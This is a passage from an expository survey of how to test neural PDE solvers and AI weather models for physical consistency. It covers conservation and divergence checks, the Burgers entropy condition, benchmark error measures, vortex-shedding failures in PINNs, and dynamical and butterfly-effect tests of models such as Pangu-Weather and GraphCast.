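A low divergence residual is weak evidence that a prediction is accurate, since even a motionless fluid has zero divergence. Zhou, Xian and Yang (2026), in *Learning Autoregressive Neural Operators on Solver-Defined Physical Constraint Manifolds*, compared several operators on rollouts of a two-dimensional periodic flow. ClawNO, which constructs its velocities to be divergence-free, had a divergence residual of about 0.000004 after 50 steps, but its velocity error was 93%. An operator trained with a divergence penalty had a larger residual, about 0.01, but an error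 of 5.6%.

### Errors from the check itself

A tester usually computes integrals and derivatives on a grid, which adds an error of its own. For example, the flow $v_x=4\sin x\cos 4y$, $v_y=-\cos x\sin 4y$ on a square of side $2\pi$ has exactly zero divergence. But on a $64\times64$ grid, central differences underestimate the steeper variation in $y$ more than the one in $x$, and the computed divergence reaches 0.096. A solver that predicted this flow perfectly would appear to create and destroy fluid. On a $128\times128$ grid, the computed divergence falls to 0.024. A violation that shrinks this way as the grid gets finer comes from the numerical derivatives, not the solver.

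Integrals have the same problem. *Stochastic Dimension Implicit Functional Projections for Global Integral Conservation in High-Dimensional PINNs* (2026) notes that one generally cannot integrate a network's output exactly, so methods that correct the total rely on numerical integration. For the temperature profile $\sin\pi x$ on a rod of length 1, the trapezoidal rule with 11 points gives 0.631 instead of the exact 0.637. A method that makes the trapezoidal sum match the correct total could therefore leave the true heat content wrong by about 0.8%.

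If the output exists only on a fixed grid, the tester can run the same check on the reference solution to see how large a violation it reports. *Read, Write, Relax* (2026) passes the reference and the prediction through the same operators so that most of the operator error cancels. It is also best to use the solver's own definition of divergence. *Geometric and Physical Constraints Synergistically Enhance Neural PDE Surrogates* (Huang and Greenberg, 2025) explains that fluid solvers often use staggered grids, which store pressure at the centres of cells and velocities on their faces. The net outflow of a cell is then a sum over its faces.

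In *An Exterior-Embedding Neural Operator Framework for Preserving Conservation Laws*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate that rounding in single-precision data limits their conservation test to a relative error of about $10^{-6}$. The test therefore cannot meaningfully compare methods whose errors differ by less than that.

### Restoring the total without repairing the solution

Suppose the tank has ten cells and the 2 missing units all belong in one of them. Adding 0.2 units to every cell restores the total exactly, but the faulty cell is still 1.8 units short, and the nine cells that were correct now each have 0.2 units too many.

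Write $e_i$ for the error in cell $i$, $\bar e$ for the average error and $N$ for the number of cells. Then

$$\frac1N\sum_i e_i^2=\bar e^{\,2}+\frac1N\sum_i(e_i-\bar e)^2 .$$

A uniform shift removes the first term and leaves the second unchanged. In the tank, the mean squared error falls from 0.40 to 0.36, so the root-mean-square error falls by only 5%. Dong and colleagues prove the same result with Fourier series, where the average is the zero-frequency component and the shift changes no other component. Shifting a finished prediction to the correct total therefore never increases its root-mean-square error, but may barely reduce it.

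### A wrong solution that conserves everything

Even a balance in every cell does not always identify the right solution. Burgers' equation without viscosity is

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\left(\frac{u^2}{2}\right)=0 .$$

Let the starting velocity be 0 to the left of $x=0$ and 1 to the right. One candidate solution keeps the jump and moves it to the right at speed $s$. To conserve $u$, the jump must satisfy the Rankine–Hugoniot condition, which says that the difference in flow across the jump equals $s$ times the difference in $u$:

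$$\tfrac12(1)^2-\tfrac12(0)^2=s\,(1-0),\qquad\text{so } s=\tfrac12 .$$

The other candidate is a spreading wave, in which $u=x/t$ between $x=0$ and $x=t$, with $u=0$ to the left and $u=1$ to the right. Both candidates pass the balance test. The region between $x=-2$ and $x=2$ contains 2 units at the start, and half a unit flows out on the right by $t=1$, leaving 1.5 units in each case. However, the two candidates then differ by as much as 0.5 at $x=\tfrac12$.

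The spreading wave is correct. The fluid on the right moves faster, so it pulls away, and the speed changes smoothly from one side to the other. A real fluid also has a little viscosity, and as the viscosity tends to zero, the solution approaches the spreading wave.

The entropy condition encodes this choice without solving the viscous equation. For Burgers' equation, it requires

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\left(\frac{u^2}{2}\right)+\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\left(\frac{u^3}{3}\right)\le 0,$$

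so the quantity $u^2/2$ may disappear but never appear from nothing. (Mathematicians call it an entropy, although its sign is opposite to that of entropy in thermodynamics, which cannot decrease in a closed system.) Between $-2$ and 2 there is 1 unit of it at the start, and one third flows out. The spreading wave contains exactly the remaining two thirds. The moving jump contains three quarters, so it has created one twelfth of a unit and is not allowed. With the starting values reversed, 1 on the left and 0 on the right, a jump at the same speed destroys one twelfth, which makes it a legitimate shock.

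An ordinary residual test could miss the moving jump, just as it could miss the jumps in the Allen–Cahn example. Singha checks the entropy inequality in each cell and counts the cells where $u^2/2$ increases by more than the net flow into the cell can account for. In a slightly viscous Burgers problem, about 23% of cells still violated the inequality after training, by small amounts. Some of these violations may come from how the check approximates the flows between cells.

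Singha also tests the jump condition, taking the shock speed to be the average of the predicted velocities on the two sides. For Burgers' equation, the condition then holds by algebra for any two velocities, so the reported agreement to about $4\times10^{-10}$ is not evidence that the shocks were right. A meaningful test would track the front between two output times and compare its measured speed with the speed the jump condition requires.

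### Energy, positivity and roughness

Some quantities should decrease at a known rate. For the heated rod with both ends at zero, multiplying the heat equation by $u$ and integrating gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\int_0^L\frac{u^2}{2}\,dx=-D\int_0^L\left(\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}\right)^2dx .$$

The left-hand side is the rate of change of an energy-like quantity, and the right-hand side can never be positive, so an output in which this quantity increases must be wrong. Comparing the two sides is a better test because it also catches outputs that decay too fast. In a frictionless system the energy should stay constant, so an energy check would have caught the error in the PINNs described earlier that brought a frictionless pendulum to rest.

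Densities and concentrations cannot be negative, and a fraction must lie between 0 and 1. *FluxNet* (2026) reports the percentage of grid points, over all times, that break such a limit and the average size of the violation at those points. Both measures are worth reporting because rare, large violations have different consequences from common, tiny ones.

Repairing negative values can break conservation. If three cells contain $-1$, 3 and 8 units, setting the negative value to zero raises the total from 10 to 11. Subtracting the same amount from every cell to correct a total that is too high can push empty cells below zero. The tester should therefore check positivity and conservation on the same output, after all corrections.

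Another useful quantity is the total variation, the sum of $|u_{i+1}-u_i|$ over neighbouring cells. It should not grow in problems such as one-dimensional Burgers flow without sources, so growth indicates false ripples. Singha penalised this growth during training and reduced the average growth over single steps to zero.

### Symmetry

If we rotate the initial state of a flow by 90 degrees, the solution should rotate with it, provided that the domain, boundary conditions and forcing rotate too. Mathematically, the solver $f$ should satisfy

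$$f(\mathcal T w)=\mathcal T f(w)$$

for every input $w$, where $\mathcal T$ is the rotation. This property is called equivariance. For a velocity field, $\mathcal T$ has to move the arrows to their new positions and also turn them. The test needs no reference solution, only two runs of the network. On a square grid it is exact for quarter turns and reflections, but other angles require interpolation, which adds error. A solver that always returns zero passes.

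Huang and Greenberg compared symmetry and conservation as constraints on a U-Net, a type of convolutional network. They used decaying turbulence and shallow-water waves in a closed basin, and kept the networks' parameter counts about the same. For the waves, they trained on 50 simulations of 50 hours each. To conserve water, the network subtracted the average change in surface height at each step. To make the turbulent flow divergence-free, the network predicted a potential $a$ and set $v_x=\partial a/\partial y$ and $v_y=-\partial a/\partial x$, so the two terms of the divergence cancel.

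Symmetry and conservation constraints both improved long rollouts, with symmetry helping more. Networks with both constraints did best, including on starting states and durations outside the training range. Training an unconstrained network on rotated copies of the data makes it only approximately equivariant, and that equivariance may not hold on unfamiliar inputs.

### The distribution of energy over scales

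A prediction can have the right total and a small average error but lack fine detail. A Fourier transform separates the output into waves of different lengths, so a tester can measure the error at each scale. Takamoto, Praditia and colleagues made this a standard part of benchmarking in *PDEBENCH* (2022), a collection of datasets for 11 PDEs. They argued that root-mean-square error (RMSE) is a poor guide on its own, especially for turbulence and sharp fronts, and added three physical measures:

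- cRMSE compares conserved totals. It is $\|\sum\hat u-\sum u\|_2/N$, where the sums run over the predicted and reference values.
- bRMSE is the RMSE on the boundary.
- fRMSE measures the error in a band of wave numbers from $k_{\min}$ to $k_{\max}$:

$$\mathrm{fRMSE}=\frac{1}{k_{\max}-k_{\min}+1}\sqrt{\sum_{k=k_{\min}}^{k_{\max}}\big|\mathcal F(\hat u)(k)-\mathcal F(u)(k)\big|^2},$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the discrete Fourier transform. The low band covers wave numbers 0 to 4, the middle band 5 to 12, and the high band everything from 13 upward.

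For a single snapshot, cRMSE is the absolute value of the average error $\bar e$. In the ten-cell tank it is 0.2, while the RMSE is 0.63, so shifting the whole prediction by a constant could remove $0.2^2/0.63^2 \approx 10\%$ of the squared error. Unlike a balance test, cRMSE compares the prediction with the reference solution and ignores the flows, so it cannot detect a loss that the prediction shares with the reference.

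When Takamoto and colleagues reduced the diffusion in Burgers' equation until strong discontinuities formed, a Fourier neural operator's error in the high-frequency band rose by a factor of about 100. They attribute this to the limited range of frequencies the operator uses.

Some current benchmarks still use these measures. *ALETHEIA* (2026), a dataset for using heat to find defects in materials, uses the PDEBench set and a measure of image similarity. RealPDEBench lists nine measures for predictions of real-world data, none of which is a conservation balance. Four of the nine are physical: the errors in Fourier bands, in the frequencies of the spatially summed signal, in the kinetic energy of fluctuations, and in time-averaged velocity profiles. The kinetic energy measure would expose the false steady wakes behind cylinders described earlier, because a steady flow has no fluctuations.

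Measures with the same name may not be comparable. RealPDEBench's fRMSE divides by the number of frequencies inside the square root, while PDEBench's divides outside it. If all $n$ frequencies in a band have error $\epsilon$, RealPDEBench's fRMSE is $\epsilon$ and PDEBench's is $\epsilon/\sqrt n$. *Read, Write, Relax* instead divides the energy of the error by the energy of the true solution in the same band, then takes the square root. A prediction with no fine detail then scores 1 in the high-frequency band, even if that band has so little energy that the absolute error looks negligible.

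Comparing only the amount of energy at each scale is a weaker test, because a wave in the wrong place has the same energy spectrum as one in the right place. *Out-of-distribution generalization of deep-learning surrogates for 2D PDE-generated dynamics* (2026) uses the cosine similarity between the predicted and true spectra. This also ignores overall strength, so a predicted field twice as strong as the true one would still score perfectly. The study also reports the RMSE and conserved quantities such as total mass, which together detect those errors.

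### When the reference has the wrong physics

Most of these measures use the output of a conventional solver as the truth, but that output has numerical errors too. For example, a simple upwind scheme for the convection equation that moves the wave half a grid cell per step conserves the total exactly. The true wave also keeps its height, but in this scheme a wave eight cells long loses about 8% of its height at each step, and more than half of it in ten steps.

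Patel (2026), in *The Symbol of the Surrogate*, tested whether networks learn such errors. Patel trained identical networks on data from schemes with different characteristic errors, some damping waves and others shifting them, then fed in one wave at a time and measured how each network changed its height and position. The networks reproduced the errors of their own training scheme. The difference between networks trained on two schemes reached more than 99.8% of what perfect imitation would produce. Because this imitation would improve a network's score on held-out data from the same scheme, single waves with known exact evolution are a useful extra test for linear equations. Another is to check that the energy of a convected wave stays constant.

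### Methods that enforce conservation

If $M$ is the sum of the network's outputs $U_i$ and $m_0$ is the correct total, a uniform shift adds $(m_0-M)/N$ to every value. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Correction for Ensuring Conservation Laws in Neural Operators*, replace the equal shares with learned ones:

$$U_i^{\text{new}}=U_i+(m_0-M)\,A_i,\qquad \sum_i A_i=1 .$$

The total is exact for any shares $A_i$. In the tank example, giving the whole correction to the faulty cell would repair it completely, but to do this the network has to learn where its errors tend to be.

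Quadratic quantities, such as the energy of a wave, need a different correction. If $\sum_i U_i^2$ should equal $c_0$, Baez and colleagues multiply every value by $\sqrt{c_0/\sum_i U_i^2}$. Liu and colleagues add a learned step:

$$U^{\text{new}}=\sqrt{\frac{c_0}{\sum_i U_i^2}}\left(U-2\,\frac{\sum_i U_iA_i}{\sum_i A_i^2}\,A\right).$$

Here the components of $A$ need not sum to 1. The expression in brackets is the mirror image of $U$ in a plane perpendicular to $A$. Reflection does not change a vector's length, so the network can adjust the shape of the output without affecting the conserved quantity.

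In *FluxNet*, the network predicts transport between neighbouring cells, so conservation holds in each cell as well as over the whole domain. For incompressible flow, Zhou and colleagues remove the part of each predicted update that would create divergence or change the boundary values. They then move the resulting state to the nearest one that has zero divergence and the correct boundary values, which stops small errors from accumulating over a rollout.

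### Does exact conservation reduce the solution error?

Enforcing a conservation law usually makes the solution more accurate, though often only slightly, and some ways of enforcing it make the solution much worse. The table gives relative solution errors, with the method that Liu and colleagues or Zhou and colleagues propose in the last column. Projection means replacing the output with the nearest one that satisfies the constraint, and FNO stands for Fourier neural operator. The results from Zhou and colleagues are for 50-step rollouts.

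| Problem | Source | No constraint | Penalty | Projection | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D advection, PINN | Baez and colleagues | 16.2% | 1.05% | 0.83% | – |
| Wave, PINN | Baez and colleagues | 3.27% | 1.97% | 1.95% | – |
| Korteweg–de Vries, PINN | Baez and colleagues | 8.66% | 15.4% | 8.18% | – |
| Reaction–diffusion, PINN | Baez and colleagues | 0.195% | 0.209% | 0.121% | – |
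| Conservative Allen–Cahn, FNO | Liu and colleagues | 2.01% | 2.24% | 99.7% | 1.65% |
| Shallow water, FNO | Liu and colleagues | 0.257% | 0.282% | 0.301% | 0.232% |
| Periodic flow, FNO | Zhou and colleagues | failed | 5.57% | 5.03% | 4.29% |
| Flow in a box with a moving lid, FNO | Zhou and colleagues | 0.58% | 0.50% | 1.62% | 0.39% |

Penalties increased the error in four of these problems, and their effect depends heavily on their weight. Liu and colleagues penalised changes in $\sum_i U_i^2$ on a transport problem. The error was 8.3% without the penalty, 8.2% with a weight of 0.0001 and 90% with a weight of 0.001.

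The 99.7% error is surprising, because moving a finished prediction to the nearest one with the correct total cannot take it further from the true solution. Liu and colleagues also applied the projection during training, so the failure probably arose there or in the numerical procedure that computes the projection. It does not show that conserving mass is harmful. Their learned correction lowered the average error in all 21 combinations of network and problem, by 3% to about 50%, though some of the gains were smaller than the variation between runs. Adding the same extra layers without the conservation step did not help consistently, so the larger network alone does not explain the gains.

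Dong and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, testing five networks on six problems. Adding the uniform correction after training reduced the error in all 30 cases, but the median reduction was only about 3.5%. The largest was 31%, for a network with a severe conservation error. On the diffusion problem, where every network already conserved the total to within 1.4%, the error fell by between 1% and 8%.

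Building the same correction into training produced both larger improvements and larger increases in error. The error fell in 25 cases, by up to 42%, stayed the same in one and rose in four, including two by about 20%. The guarantee for finished predictions no longer applies because training with the correction changes what the network learns.

The exception mentioned earlier, where a uniform shift seemed to raise a PINN's error on two-dimensional advection from 1.6% to 8%, may be due to a misprint. Baez and colleagues write that the penalty method had the lowest error in three of their 15 comparisons, but in their printed numbers it has the lowest error in only one. The count would be three if the ordinary PINN's error were 15.8% instead of 1.58%, in which case the shift halved the error. Enforcing the quadratic quantity on the same problem gave an error of 22.5%, which is worse than the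 ordinary PINN's error whichever figure is correct.

In some of these comparisons, conservation cannot explain the difference in error. On the periodic flow, projection and the method of Zhou and colleagues had almost identical divergence but different errors. When Zhou and colleagues moved both networks to a finer grid without retraining, their method had an error of 4.5%, while the projected network's average error was more than 5,000 times the size of the solution, even though its divergence residual was still below 0.00001. For the box, enforcing zero divergence but not the boundary values raised the error of their method from 0.39% to 7.4%, far above the unconstrained network's error.

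Exact conservation also doesn't stop errors from building up. In Singha's Burgers test, the total stayed correct to within $10^{-9}$ over 40 steps, while the mean squared error grew from about 0.000001 to 0.00028. Training on sequences of up to eight steps reduced the final error to 0.00006 but didn't change how well the network conserved the total.

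## What have specialists found by running experiments whose outcome they already knew?

When a flame briefly touches the middle of a long, cold rod, the heat equation predicts that the warm patch stays centred there and spreads into a bell shape, and that no part of the rod becomes colder than it was at the start. The patch's width grows as $\sqrt{2Dt}$, so it takes four times as long to become twice as wide. A solver can make a qualitative error, such as letting the patch drift to the right, or a quantitative one, such as spreading it at half the correct speed.

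Specialists in fluids and weather know from theory, measurements and decades of simulation how a flow or the atmosphere should respond in many situations. They can run a neural solver on one of these situations and compare the result with the known response. This is useful when there is no exact solution, and they can choose a situation unlike anything in the training data. If the experiment is fair, a wrong response shows that the solver fails to reproduce some of the physics. A correct response is weaker evidence, because the training data may have included similar cases.

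### Flow past a cylinder

The wake behind a cylinder is steady up to a Reynolds number of about 48 and sheds vortices above it. Each vortex pushes the cylinder sideways, so the lift force oscillates, and the average drag is higher than in a steady wake.

In *Predictive Limitations of Physics-Informed Neural Networks in Vortex Shedding*, Chuang and Barba (2023) ran the same PINN code on both sides of this threshold. At Reynolds number 40, the code gave a drag coefficient (the drag in dimensionless form) of 1.60, compared with 1.63 from their conventional solver and about 1.5 to 1.7 from earlier experiments. The code had also reproduced a decaying pattern of vortices that has an exact solution.

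At Reynolds number 200, the PINN matched the conventional solver until about 75 time units, where one unit is the time the oncoming flow takes to travel one cylinder diameter. The conventional solver's flow then began shedding vortices, while the PINN's stayed steady. The PINN's drag coefficient was 0.95 instead of 1.38. Earlier simulations that assumed a steady flow had found 0.83 and 0.97, so the drag also shows that the PINN had wrongly reached the steady solution.

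Small disturbances start vortex shedding in a real wake, and rounding and other numerical errors start it in a conventional simulation. The lack of a disturbance can't be the main reason the first PINN produced no shedding, because a second PINN failed to sustain it even with data that already contained fully developed shedding. Chuang and Barba gave the second PINN 16 snapshots from the conventional solver, covering about three shedding periods, and trained it to continue the flow for another 60 time units using the equations. It stopped producing new vortices almost as soon as the data ended. The last ones drifted downstream, and the wake went back towards the steady state.

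To find out how the oscillation was lost, they split the flow during the data period into dynamic modes. Each mode is a spatial pattern that is multiplied by a fixed complex number $\lambda$ from one snapshot to the next. The angle of $\lambda$ gives the mode's frequency, and $|\lambda|$ shows whether it grows or decays. A periodic flow repeats, so all its modes should have $|\lambda|=1$. The conventional solver's modes all had $|\lambda|$ equal or very close to 1. The PINN had the main modes too, but it had fitted the data partly with strong modes that decayed. The strongest of these had a strength of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the shedding mode.

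Chuang and Barba suspect that the decay comes from spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn slow variations before fast ones. They could not tell whether the decay is inherent in PINNs or came from too little training. Rohrhofer and colleagues' explanation, that the steady wake also satisfies the equations, fits the result equally well.

Later work suggests that the difficulty is in finding the oscillation over a long time span. Delcey and colleagues describe another recent attempt in which a single network covered the whole time span. The solution started from a slightly asymmetric flow and still settled into a nearly symmetric steady wake. Their own PINN reproduced vortex shedding without data, using a much stronger asymmetry and short time windows, so a PINN can represent shedding.

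With the corrected pressure, the simulation stayed accurate for 58 time units, or about ten shedding periods. The average drag coefficient then rose from 1.51 to about 1.6 within two more periods, while the correct value is 1.49. A shorter test would have missed this drift. Errors may accumulate because each window uses the pressure from the previous one, but Delcey and colleagues have not proved that this is the cause.

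### Four experiments on a weather model

Unlike the PINNs above, which had the equations in their loss, most learned weather models are trained without them. They train on ERA5, an hourly reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The network learns to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead, and a rollout, which repeatedly feeds its predictions back in as input, gives a longer forecast.

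Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, ran four classic experiments on Pangu-Weather, a model from Huawei. It consists of four separately trained networks, with time steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. Hakim and Masanam started from an average winter or summer atmosphere $\bar x$, which is smoother than the weather on any real day. Pangu-Weather would not leave this state unchanged, so they subtracted the drift at every step:

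$$x_{t+1}=N(x_t)-\big[N(\bar x)-\bar x\big]+f .$$

Here $N$ is the network and $f$ is an optional external influence, such as heating. If $x_t=\bar x$ and $f=0$, the next state is also $\bar x$, so any change must come from the disturbance the experimenter adds.

Signals in the real atmosphere travel at limited speeds, so the researchers kept the disturbances local to see whether the same was true in the network. In all four experiments, the signals spread outward from the source. The researchers had expected the network to respond all over the globe at once, because nothing in its training enforces a speed limit.

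The first experiment heated a strip of the tropics by 0.1 °C per day. Theory predicts that low-level winds converge along the equator, that a rotating flow forms on either side of the equator at the western end of the heating, and that waves travel out towards the poles. All of this appeared within 20 days, and the waves were stronger in the winter hemisphere, as expected.

For the second experiment, Hakim and Masanam placed a trough of low pressure high above the western North Pacific in winter. A surface cyclone formed east of it, and by the fourth day the two were nearly aligned, as in a mature storm. In summer conditions, the cyclones were much weaker.

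The third experiment tested geostrophic adjustment. Away from the equator, large-scale winds blow nearly along lines of equal pressure instead of straight towards low pressure, because the Coriolis force from the Earth's rotation balances the pressure force. This is called geostrophic balance. Hakim and Masanam started the experiment out of balance, with a 100-metre dip in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface (about halfway up the atmosphere by mass) and no matching wind. The table shows the response.

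| Time | Depth of the dip | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 m | None |
| 1 hour | 89 m | About 5 m/s, towards the low |
| 3 hours | 74 m | Up to about 10 m/s, turning clockwise |
| 6 hours | 58 m | Nearly along the height contours |

The wind turned in the right direction for the northern hemisphere and at a reasonable speed. If a constant pressure force accelerates air from rest at 40°N, the wind takes about 9 hours to turn through a right angle. When Hakim and Masanam moved the dip to the equator, where the Coriolis force vanishes, the wind turned more slowly.

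In the last experiment, they added low-pressure systems of different strengths to the summer Atlantic. Those weaker than about 5 hPa did not intensify, while stronger ones grew into hurricanes. A strong one decayed quickly when they removed all the water vapour, which is correct because condensing vapour powers a hurricane.

These passes are not equally convincing. Hakim and Masanam built the starting disturbances for the cyclone and the hurricanes from the pattern that typically accompanies low pressure at that place in ERA5, so the network had been trained on many similar situations and could have reproduced what usually happens next. It could also have learned that storms in dry air tend not to develop, without representing the heat from condensation. The adjustment result is harder to explain this way, because a deep dip with no wind around it is very unusual outside the tropics. But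 all the comparisons are qualitative, and Hakim and Masanam did not run the same experiments on a physics-based model.

### Are the winds in balance?

Bonavita (2023), in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, looked at ordinary forecasts from the same model and was much less impressed. The geostrophic wind is

$$\mathbf V_g=\frac1f\,\hat{\mathbf k}\times\nabla\Phi,\qquad f=2\Omega\sin\varphi ,$$

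where $\Phi$ is the geopotential (height times gravity) on a pressure surface, $\hat{\mathbf k}$ points upward, $\Omega$ is the Earth's rotation rate and $\varphi$ is the latitude. The difference between the actual and the geostrophic wind is the ageostrophic wind. It is usually small, but it matters because air rises and rain forms where it converges near the ground.

The ratio of ageostrophic to geostrophic wind stayed close to its ERA5 value in conventional forecasts from the European weather centre ECMWF, but in Pangu-Weather it was too low from the start and fell further as the forecast went on. Pangu-Weather's vertical motion, which Bonavita calculated from the horizontal winds, was about 40% weaker than in conventional forecasts with the same nominal resolution. Pangu-Weather also forecast storms that were too weak. Five and a half days ahead, it predicted a central pressure of 986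 hPa for Typhoon Doksuri, compared with 957 hPa in the conventional forecast and 944 hPa in reality.

*Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026) contrasts Bonavita's findings with those of Hakim and Masanam. The findings are compatible, because Hakim and Masanam mostly tested the kind of response a model produces, while Bonavita tested its size. A model can turn the wind in the correct direction and still produce too little of the flow that makes rain.

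Blurring may also explain part of the discrepancy. Training to minimise the average error makes forecasts smooth, and geostrophic balance holds best at large scales, so a blurred version of the real atmosphere would also look too balanced. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) repeats Bonavita's test on three other models: GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather. At most heights, GraphCast and Aurora were slightly closer to balance than ERA5, and ArchesWeather was much closer. Smoothing the ERA5 data to each model's effective resolution removed most of these differences.

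So these models seem to relate wind and pressure correctly at the scales they resolve. Their blurred forecasts may still be inadequate for someone who needs to know where air will rise or how deep a typhoon will be, and for that purpose the unsmoothed comparison is the relevant one.

Another way to test the links between variables is to correct one and see whether the others improve, as they should in a physically consistent model. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) describes such a test on FourCastNet, Aurora, Prithvi WxC and GraphCast. Each model received perfect values of temperature, wind or pressure partway through a 60-day forecast. The two general-purpose "foundation" models, Aurora and Prithvi WxC, spread the correction sensibly, even in the tropics.

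The tropical result is harder to count as a pass. A 1969 hypothesis predicted it, but for decades most specialists assumed that such corrections largely fail in the tropics. The experiment therefore tests the hypothesis as well as the models.

### The butterfly effect

Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), use "butterfly effect" to mean a limit on how much better initial data can extend a forecast. In conventional models of the atmosphere, tiny errors grow much faster than large ones, mainly in thunderstorms, and then spread to larger scales. If errors of every size doubled daily, halving the initial error would always gain one more day of useful forecast. Because tiny errors grow faster than that, reducing an already very small initial error barely extends the forecast.

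In a 2023 pilot study, the researchers found no sign of the butterfly effect in Pangu-Weather. Their new study covers six models. They ran each model five times from almost identical states, which differed by a thousandth of the uncertainty in current weather analyses, and measured how quickly the winds diverged. They repeated the test with ICON, a conventional model, at several resolutions for comparison. Some of the AI models produced numerical noise larger than the differences under study, so the table separates runs with this noise from runs without it.

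| Expected behaviour | ICON | AI runs without noise | AI runs with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast growth in the first 12 hours | Yes, about 100,000-fold in wind variance at the finest resolution | No | To varying degrees |
| Growth concentrated where it rains | Yes | No | No |
| Pattern differs from that of ordinary forecast uncertainty | Yes, correlation about 0.2 | No, correlation above 0.5 | Varies |
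| Growth begins at small scales | Yes | No | Partly, because of the noise |
| Diverging winds drive most of the growth | Yes | No, 30–40% | No |
| Forecast range has a limit | Yes, 12–13 days | No | Some indication, 15–17 days in the clearest cases |

Pangu-Weather and Aurora ran without noise, as did FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on ordinary processors (CPUs). But on graphics processors (GPUs), FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed faster initial growth, which Selz and Craig attribute to the lower numerical precision on GPUs and to small random variations between runs.

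GraphCast came closest to ICON's rate of error growth, and a tester who measured only that might have passed it. But its errors appeared all over the globe instead of in rainy areas. At small scales, they also stopped growing while still at least ten times smaller than the differences between unrelated runs. Running GraphCast on a CPU cut the spread between runs to about a fifth.

The expected outcome comes from simulations, since nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with a tiny change. Selz and Craig trust the conventional models more on this question, and cite *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) for an alternative view. Even if the conventional models are wrong about the limit of predictability, error growth that depends on the type of processor is not physical.

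Selz and Craig blame the AI models' failure on the training data. The training analyses differ from the true weather by far more than the tiny errors in the experiment, so the models have no examples of how such errors grow. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, also point to the data, but because ERA5 leaves out the smallest and fastest processes.

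Researchers used the Lorenz 96 system, a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables coupled to 256 fast ones, to test whether neural networks reproduce the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of small errors. Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, made good forecasts but did not reproduce the effect. In networks given all the variables at every time step of the solver, errors grew rapidly, much as they do in the real system, but forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Both kinds of network were trained to minimise the mean squared error, so that choice of loss cannot be the main reason the first kind lacked the effect.

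Pangu-Weather behaved similarly. Its 24-hour network produced useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and tiny errors grew slowly. Tiny errors grew much faster with the 1-hour network, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is less clean, because the 1-hour network has to run 24 times as often and adds some error at each step. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the 1-hour network's error growth is the real butterfly effect, and they note that the smallest scales gained an unphysical amount of energy.

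So a model can fail this test and still forecast well, and the same missing detail may explain both the failure and the accuracy. Selz and Craig see no sign that the failure harms everyday forecasts, whose initial errors are much larger. But it matters to a scientist using the model to study how far ahead the weather is predictable.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict earlier weather from later weather. A network trained on ERA5 did so with useful accuracy for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Predicting backwards should be nearly impossible because friction and diffusion erase information, and a conventional solver blows up when run backwards. The 
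problem is similar to deducing a rod's earlier temperature from a later one.

A neural network that "backcasts", or predicts an earlier state from a later one, need not violate the second law of thermodynamics, though specialists who ran this test write that it appears to. The network can estimate which past was likely without reversing anything. For example, if we know that a rod always starts with a single smooth hump of heat, we can often guess the original hump well from a later temperature profile. Successful backcasting does suggest that a network can predict well without stepping through the physics as a solver would.

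### Which initial conditions drive a forecast?

Meteorologists often ask how a forecast would change if the starting state were slightly different. Let $J$ be one number from the forecast, such as the wind speed in a storm three days ahead, and let $x_0$ be the initial state. The gradient $\partial J/\partial x_0$ measures how much each initial value affects $J$. For the long rod, this gradient is known from theory. If $J$ is the later temperature at one point, the gradient is a bell curve centred on that point, with width $\sqrt{2Dt}$, and is positive everywhere.

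Calculating such gradients for a conventional weather model requires an adjoint, a second program that carries sensitivities backwards in time and takes a lot of work to write. With a neural network, standard software can calculate them in a single call. *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models* (2025) estimates that this cuts the time needed from days or weeks on a supercomputer to minutes or hours on a graphics processor. But it also warns that a model can fit the data well and still have uninformative gradients.

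For instance, suppose two neighbouring places have the same temperature in every training example, $a=b$, and the correct forecast is $a$. A network that outputs $2b-a$ makes perfect forecasts on this data. But its sensitivity to $a$ is $-1$ instead of $1$, so it would predict cooling if someone warmed the first place alone.

One common check is to change an input slightly, rerun the network and see whether the output changes as the gradient predicts. The faulty network above would pass, because this only tests whether the software has differentiated the network correctly. Testing the physics requires comparing the gradient with one from the true equations. *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (2026) makes this comparison for Rayleigh–Bénard convection, the motion of a fluid heated from below. Here $J$ is the average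 temperature in a target region after 20 forecast steps. The test compares the network's gradients with those of an adjoint model at every earlier step, using relative error and cosine similarity, the second of which does not depend on the gradients' overall size.

Gradients can also show which changes to the initial state would have improved a forecast. *Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models* (2025) defines $J$ as the total forecast error in a chosen region. According to *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast's gradients to adjust ERA5 initial conditions and cut 10-day forecast errors by 86%.

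This shows that the gradients can improve GraphCast's forecasts, but does not prove they are physically correct. The adjustments might fix real errors in ERA5, or they might compensate for errors in GraphCast. Starting a different model from the adjusted state helps distinguish these explanations, since corrections to ERA5 should help both models. Calculating a forecast's error requires knowing the weather that followed, so this method cannot directly improve a forecast of the future.

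### Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a force that also applies to falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

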